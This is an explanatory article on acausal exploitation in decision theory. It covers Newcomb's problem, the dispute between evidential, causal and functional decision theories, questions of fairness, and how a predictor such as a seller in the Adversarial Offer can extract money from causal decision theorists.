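# Acausal exploitation: how predictors can profit from an agent's past, present or future decision procedure

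## What are predictors, and what does acausal exploitation mean?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its options. In most textbook problems, the way the agent decides has no bearing on its surroundings. For example, a farmer's method of deciding whether to plant has no bearing on the weather. Acausal exploitation arises in problems where a predictor forecasts what the agent will choose and acts on the forecast, for instance by filling a box with money or by making a threat. The predictor may be a person, a machine or an automatic process. Some agents lose money to predictors because they treat the forecast as a fixed fact on which their choice has no bearing.

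### Newcomb's problem

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced philosophers to the standard example, which the physicist William Newcomb had devised. An agent can take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both it and a clear box that holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and has good reason to trust the forecast. In Nozick's story, as far as the agent knows, the predictor has never been wrong about the agent's choices and has often been right about those of similar people.

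| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about how things turn out. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever choice the agent makes, and that the agent cares only about dollars. The news value of each choice is then:

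- one-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: *p* × $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000, which comes to $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000

One-boxing is worth more than two-boxing when 2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, or *p* > 0.5005. At *p* = 0.5005, each is worth $500,500. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that causes the best expected results, holding fixed whatever the act cannot causally affect. Here, that includes the contents of the opaque box. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, as both columns of the table show, and the predictor's accuracy does not enter either calculation. A CDT agent that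 knows what sort of agent it is may be nearly certain that the opaque box is empty and still take both boxes, because $1,000 is better than nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* extends the point to a predictor who is certain to be right. Even then, on the causal view, an agent who takes only the opaque box and gets the million would have done better by taking both.

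Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the difference between the two theories in the notation of causal statistics. EDT maximises E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the expected utility given that the agent does *a*. CDT maximises E(*U*(*a*)), the expected utility if something outside the situation set the act to *a* without changing anything upstream of it. In Newcomb's problem, the first quantity is the average payoff among people who choose to one-box, most of whom find a million. The second is the average payoff if someone forced a whole population to one-box after the predictor had filled the boxes, in which case many would find nothing.

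Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of views on which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed. A decision procedure is the method by which an agent gets from its beliefs and preferences to a choice. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the rule as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." The best-known member of the family is functional decision theory, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet if both work, both give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, and nobody would plan for a case in which they differ. An accurate predictor has, in effect, already computed the output of the agent's decision procedure. An LDT agent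 therefore ignores the case where it two-boxes and a competent predictor predicted one-boxing. It compares one-boxing when the box is very probably full with two-boxing when the box is very probably empty, and so it one-boxes.

EDT and LDT agree about the boxes but can disagree elsewhere, as Yudkowsky and Soares show with the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them lung cancer. An agent following the standard form of EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and LDT agents smoke. The LDT agent does so because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so the cancer does not depend on the outcome of that reasoning. Some defenders of EDT have refined it so that the agent smokes, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the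 refined agent also two-boxes.

Philosophers have argued over such cases for decades, and Sjölander still finds no consensus on which theory describes rational choice. Lewis (1979) took one side in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, holding that it is rational to take the thousand however reliable the predictor is. Causal decision theorists also object that Newcomb's predictor pays people for being irrational, and this objection depends on whether the set-up is fair.

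### How a predictor might know

The most direct way to predict an agent is to read its source code, which requires no supernatural powers. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, consider a deterministic program whose source code the other party has. That party can in principle predict the program's behaviour perfectly, however the program works internally. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, expect AI systems to meet predictors more often than people do, because other agents can copy or inspect a system's code or model weights.

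A second method is simulation, which Lewis described as making a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of the predicament, and watching what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, but a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus would also do, as long as its workings match the agent's in the respects that matter for the choice. Lewis also noticed that nobody has to form a belief about the agent. The agent faces the same problem if the replica's decision triggers a machine that fills the box.

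A predictor that has neither the agent's code nor a replica of the agent can still judge the agent's character. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor's model of the agent to be a mental picture or a page of notes. Another person in the same position can also serve as a rough replica, an idea Lewis used to connect Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. If the players think alike, each player's choice is evidence about the other's, although neither causes the other. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of programmers who know an artificial agent's inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

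Past behaviour alone may be enough to predict someone's choices. Most people who play rock-paper-scissors fall into patterns, and Oesterheld and Conitzer mention online bots that use a player's earlier moves, together with data from other players, to guess the next one. By October 2020 one of these bots had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. It predicts far less reliably than Nozick's near-infallible being, but well enough to gain an advantage.

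How large an edge a predictor needs depends on the stakes. Lewis's general formula for the accuracy above which EDT favours one-boxing is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the sure prize divided by the value of the uncertain one. With a sure $1,000 and an uncertain $1,000,000, *r* is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005. The threshold would rise to 0.55 if the clear box held $100,000, and to 0.75 if it held $500,000. Whoever sets the stakes can therefore make a slight advantage sufficient. Oesterheld and Conitzer apply the same idea to a seller who profits from CDT buyers, and calculate that any accuracy above chance is enough if the seller adjusts the sums in the boxes.

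However, the predictor's edge has to concern the individual agent. Suppose 60% of people one-box and a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. Its forecasts are right 60% of the time, well above 0.5005, yet every opaque box is full and an EDT agent who knows the method takes both boxes. Lewis's formula handles this case correctly because it measures reliability as the average of two probabilities, the chance that the forecast is right if the agent takes both boxes and the chance that it is right if the agent takes only the opaque one. For this predictor they are 0 and 1, which average to 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Both probabilities are the agent's own estimates, so its choice depends on how accurate it believes the predictor to be. The predictor's earnings depend on its actual accuracy.

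### What counts as exploitation

A CDT agent usually leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000, and an EDT or LDT agent usually leaves with $1,000,000. The predictor made the CDT agent a worse offer than it made the others, but it took nothing from any of them, so it did not exploit the CDT agent.

A worse offer proves little about an agent's decision procedure. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that for any two decision theories, one can invent a problem that pays agents just for using the second, so that followers of the first earn less. They look instead for voluntary loss, in which an agent loses money although it could have walked away losing nothing. Newcomb's problem does not easily yield such a loss, because a CDT agent that foresees an empty opaque box would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play.

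Acausal exploitation, as the term is used here, means profiting from an agent by acting on a prediction of its choice, when the agent had an available option that would have avoided the loss. The loss is relative to the agent's own position had it chosen differently, not to the earnings of agents who reason in other ways. Much of the literature does not specify such a standard. Sjölander complains that authors often claim that one decision theory outperforms another without defining what performing well means.

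The distinction also matters in practice. Hardly anyone gives away millions to test a theory of choice, so a two-boxer can reasonably expect to lose little from Newcomb's problem. But Oesterheld and Conitzer stress that someone who can make money from a CDT agent has a motive to arrange the encounter.

The meaning of "available" in the definition remains in dispute. When a seller offers boxes that the agent is free to decline, every theory counts declining as an available way to avoid the loss. The theories disagree about blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer threatens only agents he predicts will pay. On the LDT view, an agent can avoid the loss by being one that refuses, since the threat then never comes. A causal decision theorist answers that once the threat has arrived, refusing only makes matters worse. Soares and Fallenstein count this case as exploitation of CDT, but a reader who accepts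 the causal theorist's answer may not.

"Acausal" describes only the dependence between the agent's present choice and the predictor's earlier forecast. The two match because both reflect how the agent decides, not because the choice causes the forecast, so nothing travels backwards in time. The predictor gets its information about the agent, and then fills the box or sends the threat, through ordinary causes.

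### Four times that matter

Whether an agent can escape a predictor depends a good deal on the order of events. Four of them need separate dates, and a week-long version of Newcomb's problem shows why:

- On Monday the predictor takes a snapshot of the agent, such as a copy of its source code. The forecast rests on this information.
- On Tuesday the agent has a chance to change itself, by rewriting its code or binding itself to a course of action.
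- On Wednesday the predictor acts, by filling the opaque box or leaving it empty.
- On Friday the agent chooses.

If the agent's chance to change itself came earlier, on Sunday, a CDT agent would take it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a binding commitment to one-box that takes effect before the predictor makes the forecast causes the million to be in the box, so CDT itself recommends making the commitment. With a 99% accurate predictor, it raises the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise allows that a causal decision theorist can think it rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition in advance while still regarding the act of one-boxing as irrational.

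On Tuesday the same agent sees no gain in committing itself. The predictor has not yet filled the opaque box, but the snapshot already exists, and nothing the agent does to itself can alter it. A CDT agent sees a gain in committing itself only before the snapshot is taken, even though the box is filled two days later. Soares and Fallenstein describe a parallel case in which two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma. A programmer who can edit one copy after the copying, but before it acts, should make it defect, because the other copy will not change with it. But if the programmer is writing the code before it is copied, the program should not follow CDT, since both copies would then defect and do badly.

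The predictor need not act before the agent chooses. Lewis pointed out that the forecast could happen at the same time as the choice or even after it, as long as the choice has no causal influence on it. The agent would face the same problem if a predictor in a sealed room worked from Monday's snapshot and filled the box on Saturday without hearing what had happened on Friday.

A predictor may also learn from a snapshot how the agent will change later. With Monday's source code, it can simulate the agent through any rewriting on Tuesday to the choice on Friday. If the code already determines that the agent will turn itself into a one-boxer, a full simulation ends in one-boxing, and the predictor puts the million in the box. A cruder predictor that considers only how Monday's program would choose forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, even though the agent will take only that box.

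## Is a predictor judging the choice or the decision procedure behind it?

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with far more money than people who take both. Some philosophers treat this as evidence against CDT and ask its defenders, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The dispute matters for exploitation because an agent may do poorly because it decides badly, or only because somebody has set up the game against agents of its kind.

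### The argument from riches

The simplest argument for one-boxing compares average returns. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000, so the argument concludes that one-boxing is rational. Wells objects in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that this begs the question, because EDT tells agents to maximise these averages and causal decision theorists deny that rational agents should. Wells therefore restates the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT end up richer in Newcomb's problem than followers of CDT, and the best explanation is supposedly that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not.

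Causal decision theorists have another explanation. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in front of them when they chose. He quoted the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had concluded that a good enough predictor who pays well for predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the choice does not cause the payment.

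The philosopher James Joyce defends two-boxing in the same way, and *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes his version of the problem. On Monday a psychologist stops you on the way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing otherwise. Your balance is already fixed, so refusing the bill leaves you $1,000 poorer than taking it.

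Wells supports the defence with a case that involves no prediction. An observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and green-eyed people tend to take both. The one-boxers get rich because of their eye colour, and they would have been $1,000 richer if they had taken both boxes. On Wells's view, one-boxers in Newcomb's problem likewise get rich because the predictor gave them a better opportunity than it gave two-boxers.

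A character in Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality* tries to make the comparison fairer by giving both agents the same opportunities. With the 90% predictor, a two-boxer finds the million in 10% of rounds and averages $101,000 over many rounds. A one-boxer who faced those same boxes would average $100,000. However, this method gives a strange result in another game, where a predictor who is right 80% of the time hides $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to choose. Whichever door the player favours, the other would have earned $80 on average instead of $20, so each door comes out worse than the other. The character eventually connects rationality with the wealth an agent creates in the long run, not the wealth it has.

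Lewis did not expect his reply to convert anyone and called the dispute a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently deny that rational people ever end up foreseeably poor in this way. Suppose a predictor convincingly announces a million for whichever choice EDT condemns. The announcement makes that choice very good news, so EDT recommends it. The predictor cannot keep the promise, because EDT would have to both condemn and recommend the same choice. Followers of EDT can therefore miss a large reward for irrationality only if the reward comes as a surprise, whereas two-boxers in Newcomb's problem expect to miss the million. Bales (2018), in *Richness and Rationality*, also holds that the argument from riches leaves the dispute over CDT unresolved.

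### Paying for a choice and paying for a procedure

Defenders of functional decision theory accept that some problems are rigged in favour of a particular decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule that always picks the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. The rule does badly on almost every problem, but it does very well if a predictor rewards exactly the agents that follow it and punishes everyone else. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem favours one-boxers in the same way, and that their winnings are no better evidence of rationality than the alphabetical rule's rewards.

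Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the charge of rewarding irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. The charge can explain why the alphabetical rule occasionally succeeds, since people already know that rule is bad. They also deny that the two cases are alike. The predictor in the alphabet case pays agents for how they reach a decision, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to a forecast of the decision. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, for whatever reason.

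On one definition, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. A problem is therefore unfair if a mind reader pays agents a million dollars for following evidential decision theory (EDT), or pays them for being likely to two-box in Newcomb's problem when they are facing a different one.

Greene draws a similar line, excluding any problem whose rewards depend essentially on which theory the agent follows. A demon that might kill CDT's followers doesn't make CDT less effective, just as poisoning everyone who took a flu drug wouldn't make the drug less effective. Newcomb's problem passes this test because its reward is conditional on one-boxing, not on irrationality. Greene thinks causal decision theorists should accept that the agents they consider rational end up worse off there.

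Greene argues that the two sides disagree about what to vary in an imaginary experiment. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the forecast fixed, two-boxing earns an extra $1,000. If the experimenter varies the decision theory that an agent adopts before the forecast, theories that recommend one-boxing earn far more. Greene favours the second experiment as a test of rational decision-making, but acknowledges that when the forecast precedes the agent's birth, no theory the agent adopts can causally affect the forecast. The experiment then measures whatever produced the agent.

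An agent's choice is harder to separate from its procedure when we consider how the predictor makes its forecast. A predictor with an agent's source code predicts the agent's choice by working through the agent's procedure. So in practice, it pays agents for having a procedure that leads to one-boxing.

We can tell whether a predictor is paying for the choice or for the procedure behind it by changing the procedure, keeping the choice the same, and seeing whether the payment changes. Suppose the options in Newcomb's problem are named "one box" and "two boxes". An agent that picks whichever option comes first alphabetically takes one box, and a predictor that runs its code fills the box, even though the agent's reason is silly. In the alphabet case, where the predictor pays only agents that choose alphabetically, an agent that picks the same act after careful thought gets nothing.

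Not every Newcomb predictor would pass this test. Wells imagines one that scans the brain for a neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have. An agent who lacks E but takes one box finds it empty, while an agent who has E and takes both boxes gets $1,001,000. This predictor rewards E, much as the observer rewards blue eyes. The reply from fairness is most convincing when the predictor models what the individual agent will choose, and less convincing the more the predictor relies on traits that only correlate with the choice.

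The definition of fairness is also open to dispute. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what it means for an outcome to depend only on behaviour in the problem at hand. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT will often do better than functional decision theory. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the box, which the agent does not control. Schwarz suspects that functional decision theory does best only on an interpretation of dependence tailored to it.

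Schwarz adds that success depends on which agents one compares. Among agents who have already received a blackmail threat, those who pay a small sum do better than those who refuse and face ruin. But agents known to refuse receive fewer threats. An engineer designing an agent to do well over its whole lifetime would count both effects, and might still avoid functional decision theory if somebody had set out to punish agents that use it.

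### A counterexample for every theory

Skalse (2021) argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that there may be no decision theory whose followers do at least as well as anyone else in every fair problem. If so, we can't settle the matter by finding one.

Let XDT stand for any decision theory. An agent may take a clear box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. Whoever sets up the game works out what XDT says about this very problem. If XDT permits taking the opaque box, the organiser leaves it empty, and otherwise puts $2,000 in it. The agent knows this rule. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option, which leaves three cases. In each, there is a rival theory, YDT, whose followers do better or at least risk less:

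| What XDT permits | Opaque box holds | XDT follower gets | What YDT recommends | YDT follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear box only | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque box | $2,000 |
| Opaque box only | $0 | $0 | Clear box | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | Clear box | $1,000 |

In the last case, an XDT follower who happens to take the clear box does as well as the YDT follower. But XDT also permits the empty box, so following it does not guarantee the better result. Adding a special instruction to XDT would solve only this problem, because the organiser can design a new pair of boxes for the amended theory. If a theory's advice depends on the agent's prior beliefs, the organiser can take those into account too.

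The organiser only needs to calculate what XDT recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to use the theory. They do not have to predict the agent who turns up or know which theory that agent follows. Every agent therefore finds the same boxes with the same contents, and a YDT follower earns more from them than an XDT follower does. This means that the defence Lewis and Joyce gave for CDT does not work here. The payment also depends only on the box taken, so there is no direct penalty for following XDT.

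In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a closely related case, in which someone keeps a copy of an agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent may win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to the FDT agent, and would compare its result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of itself. They admit that they have no general, principled way to turn one game into the other.

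The same adjustment would give each theory's followers boxes built around their own theory. Nobody could then earn more than $1,000, and followers would get that sum if their theory recommended the clear box. An EDT agent that knows its own theory can reach this recommendation, since taking the opaque box would be evidence that EDT permits it and so that the box is empty. But the agent must not treat its conclusion as settled while it is still deciding. If it were already certain that EDT forbids the opaque box, it would know that the box held $2,000 and would want to take it. Lewis discusses a similar difficulty and holds that an agent who is still deliberating cannot already be sure what it will do.

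### When do two agents face the same problem?

The counterexample works only if followers of XDT and YDT face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three senses in which they might:

- Two situations are physically equivalent if they offer the same acts in the same possible states, and the acts have the same consequences with the same value to the agents.
- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing.
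- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

The followers of XDT and YDT see identical boxes, so their situations are physically and experientially equivalent. But if each agent knows its own theory, the situations are not epistemically equivalent. Taking the opaque box would be evidence to the XDT follower that it is empty, but not to the YDT follower, whose choice is not evidence about XDT. Anyone who requires epistemic equivalence can therefore reject the counterexample.

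This requirement also undermines the argument from riches. An EDT agent and a CDT agent who know how they decide will expect to find different amounts in Newcomb's opaque box. They too therefore face different problems, and comparing their wealth doesn't show which agent decides better. The comparison is valid only if the agents cannot foresee their own choices. A causal decision theorist may welcome this result, but Skalse notes that others may not.

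Another response Skalse considers is that XDT is right to recommend the clear box because its followers would otherwise get nothing. But a YDT follower who takes the $2,000 has surely not made a mistake, so what is rational would depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems after all.

The same issue arises in a case Wells constructed against EDT. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and the agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box, then sets a light based on both the forecast and the contents. Looking at the light is free, but avoiding it costs $2,000. The EDT agent foresees that if it looked, it would pay for the box whatever the light showed, because paying would then seem the better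 news. It therefore pays to avoid the light and takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. The coin gives a CDT agent the same opportunities, but that agent looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) reports a reply from Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT. Ahmed argues that the comparison is unfair because the two agents have different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that the agents in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs about their own choices, so Ahmed's reply would defeat the argument from riches there too, in the case where it was first made.

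Weatherson then offers a game in which the agents have the same beliefs at the point where they choose differently. A player sees how a coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has accurately predicted the player's plan, but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. If the coin landed heads, "Up" earns the player 40 units for a correct guess by the demon and 400 for a wrong one. If it landed tails, "Up" earns 28 for a correct guess and 40 for a wrong one. "Down" earns 44 if the coin landed tails and the demon guesses correctly, and nothing otherwise.

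An EDT agent says "Up" after heads and "Down" after tails, which reveals the coin's result to the demon, and the agent averages 42. A causal theory that Gallow defends recommends "Up" both times, so the demon has to guess at random, and agents who follow the theory average 127. If the largest prize were reduced from 400 to a positive amount below 60, EDT would do better, even though this prize doesn't affect either agent's choice after tails, the only case where they disagree. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot coherently use the argument from riches. He leaves open whether defenders of views like functional decision theory can.

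### Losses that an agent could have declined

Earning less than a rival is weak evidence against a decision procedure if every procedure does worse than some rival in some problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Skalse on this point when they argue for looking at voluntary losses instead.

Skalse's boxes do not produce such a loss, since the worst an agent can do is leave with nothing. An organiser could charge admission to Skalse's game, but a theory can avoid that loss by recommending that its followers stay away. If the organiser also punished them for staying away, they would have no way to avoid a loss, so the loss would not be voluntary. Skalse's schema therefore does not provide a general way to make the followers of every theory accept a loss voluntarily.

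Voluntary loss also avoids the dispute over equal opportunities, because it compares an agent only with itself. An average loss is still open to some dispute because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge, EDT and CDT disagree partly about what "expected" means. A CDT agent may expect to gain from a purchase on which an observer would expect it to lose. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore regard a guaranteed loss as stronger evidence, because an agent that is sure to end up poorer cannot defend its choice by calculating the average differently.

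The standard leaves out some cases that people call exploitation. It excludes blackmail, unless an earlier disposition to refuse counts as an option the victim had. Wells's EDT agent is another borderline case. It pays a $2,000 fee that it could have refused, but no option guarantees that it loses nothing, because the box might contain an invoice whatever the agent does. The Adversarial Offer, Oesterheld and Conitzer's case against CDT, avoids both complications because the buyer can decline every box at no cost.

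## How can a predictor take money from an agent?

A predictor can take money from a CDT agent by selling it a box, from an EDT agent by sending it a carefully timed message, and from either by making a threat.

### The Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy, so both hold $3 if she expected him to buy neither. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no randomising device that she cannot predict.

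His net gain depends on his choice and on her forecast:

| | Forecast: buys B1 | Forecast: buys B2 | Forecast: buys neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buys B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buys neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The box the buyer takes holds $3 only if the forecast was wrong, which has a probability of 0.25. It is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, but he pays $1 for it, so he loses $0.25 on average and the seller gains the same amount. An EDT buyer declines both boxes, because buying either one would be evidence that it is empty.

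A CDT buyer reasons that nothing he does now can affect yesterday's forecast. Before choosing, he assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ to the seller having forecast that he would buy B1, B2 or neither. B1 contains money unless she forecast that he would buy it, so its chance of being full is *p*₀ + *p*₂. Likewise, the chance for B2 is *p*₀ + *p*₁. These chances add up to 2*p*₀ + *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one box has a chance of 1/2 or more of being full. Under CDT, the expected gain from buying that box is at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying a box.

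For example, suppose the buyer thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller forecast B1, a 30% chance that she forecast B2 and a 10% chance that she forecast neither. B2 is then full with probability 0.7, and he values buying it at $1.10. Once he has bought it, he infers from his purchase that she probably forecast B2 and left it empty. He now thinks B1 is at least 75% likely to be full and wishes he had bought it instead, just as he would have wished for B2 if he had bought B1.

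### Could a buyer be too unpredictable to exploit?

The seller can profit from a CDT buyer even if she predicts the buyer's choice with less than 75% accuracy. The buyer always takes one of the boxes, so the seller would be right half the time by guessing at random, and any improvement on that is enough. This is a reply to defenders of CDT who might say that nobody could predict a CDT buyer well enough to profit.

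The seller can make a profit at any accuracy above 1/2. Let her accuracy be 1/2 + ε, and let *m* be the number of dollars she puts in a box. After subtracting the $1 price, a CDT buyer values at least one box at *m*/2 − 1 or more, so he is sure to buy if *m* is above 2. The seller pays out (1/2 − ε) × *m* on average, so she makes a profit if *m* is below 2/(1 − 2ε). This upper limit is above 2 whenever ε is above zero. At 75% accuracy, any sum between $2 and $4 works. At 51% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.04, and a seller who uses $2.02 makes about one cent per sale.

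So the buyer is safe only if the seller can predict their choice no better than chance. The seller could probably beat chance against most people, given how predictably they play rock-paper-scissors, and could perfectly predict a deterministic program after reading its source code. If anyone so predictable didn't count as following CDT, no such program could follow CDT, a conclusion Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

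Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by asking what a person would do when each option looks worse as soon as they lean towards it. They would go back and forth, and when they stopped would depend on something like a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair, so they would in effect choose at random without meaning to. Neal concludes that a rule against randomising in such a case amounts to a rule against using CDT, which makes the case uninteresting. He argues this for a related betting game and leaves open whether it applies to the Adversarial Offer.

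Neal's argument is not strong enough to protect the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. He holds that a predictor would need to simulate a person's thoughts in detail to reach even 80% accuracy in his game, but the Adversarial Offer is profitable at 51%. A buyer who wavers between the boxes might still settle slightly more often on the one he considered first. A deterministic program given the same inputs will go through the same steps and make the same choice each time.

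### Would tossing a coin help?

Suppose the buyer does have a coin that the seller cannot predict. If he uses it to pick a box, the chance that the box is empty is at most 1/2. He then gains at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average, so the original offer no longer makes money for the seller.

However, standard CDT does not require him to toss the coin. Choosing at random between two options can't have a higher causal expected value than the better of the two, so a CDT buyer is at best indifferent between tossing the coin and picking the better option. The seller can still exploit CDT buyers who break ties alphabetically. She can also try to prevent ties by adding a cent to B1 regardless of her forecast.

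Oesterheld and Conitzer then consider a buyer who always randomises when he is indifferent, and whom the extra cent doesn't sway. The seller might leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, since she may be able to foresee that he will use the coin even if she can't tell how it will land. But then he no longer knows that at least one box is full, and if he thinks both are probably empty, under CDT he should keep his dollar.

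A seller who can watch the buyer can deter him from randomising. She fills the boxes according to her forecast as usual, but takes all the money out if she sees him toss a coin, or if a brain scan shows him counting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Randomising now causes the boxes to be empty, so a buyer who follows CDT won't do it. He is left with the original three options and buys a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting randomising is harder than predicting a deliberate choice.

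If the seller can't watch the buyer, she can raise the prize to make up for his suspicion that both boxes are empty, but she then has to predict more accurately. A buyer who thought there was a 50% chance that both were empty might need a prize of more than $4 to buy. With a prize that large, the seller profits only if the box he takes is full less than a quarter of the time. So any edge over chance is enough for the original offer, but not for every version designed to deal with randomising.

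### Choices that undermine themselves

Some causal decision theorists also require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best by CDT's standards once the agent knows it will make that choice. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, because an agent that is sure it will take both boxes still gains $1,000 by doing so.

None of the three options in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable. A buyer who knows he will take B1 would rather have B2, and one who knows he will take B2 would rather have B1. If he knows he will decline, he should think that both boxes are probably full, and he would rather buy one. If he has a coin the seller can't predict, taking each box with probability 1/2 is ratifiable. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise, this option isn't ratifiable either, since a buyer who knows he will use the coin would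 rather keep his dollar. The defender of CDT then has to assume that the buyer can hide even the fact that he is randomising.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the assumption that a CDT buyer should rely on the probabilities he had before deliberating. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, an option must maximise expected utility at the moment of choice. The buyer can't rationally settle on either box or on declining, so he should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT buyer, who gains nothing.

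If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, and neither is indecision. Schwarz says declining still seems better than buying. He also understands the view that rationality gives no advice here, but he sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right. His reply therefore defends CDT against the charge that it recommends buying, but doesn't give a predictable agent a clear reason to decline.

The buyer could have that reason to decline and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he could consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Both purchases then look like losses, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing on every set, so he takes both boxes. This changes CDT considerably, because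 the agent no longer maximises expected utility in the ordinary sense.

A causal decision theorist may instead dismiss the case as irrelevant because CDT wasn't designed for such situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that they have little to say to this objection. But the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's merits, so it is awkward to accept one as a test and reject the other. And even if CDT was never meant for predictable agents, those agents would still need some other theory for making decisions.

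### Paying to avoid the offer

In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer loses money on average, but he is certain to lose only if the seller is never wrong. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. On Sunday the seller makes her forecast. On Monday she tells the buyer that if he pays her $0.20, she will not offer him the boxes on Tuesday. She has not tried to forecast whether he will accept, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

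He can avoid any loss by refusing on both days. But a CDT buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance. He treats that future purchase like any other event in the world, so he values it as an outsider would, at −$0.25. Paying $0.20 looks better, so he pays. The seller has now taken a certain $0.20 from him without handing over any boxes.

The order of the steps matters. If the seller let him buy a box first and then charged a fee to reverse the purchase, he might foresee paying the fee and so decide not to buy.

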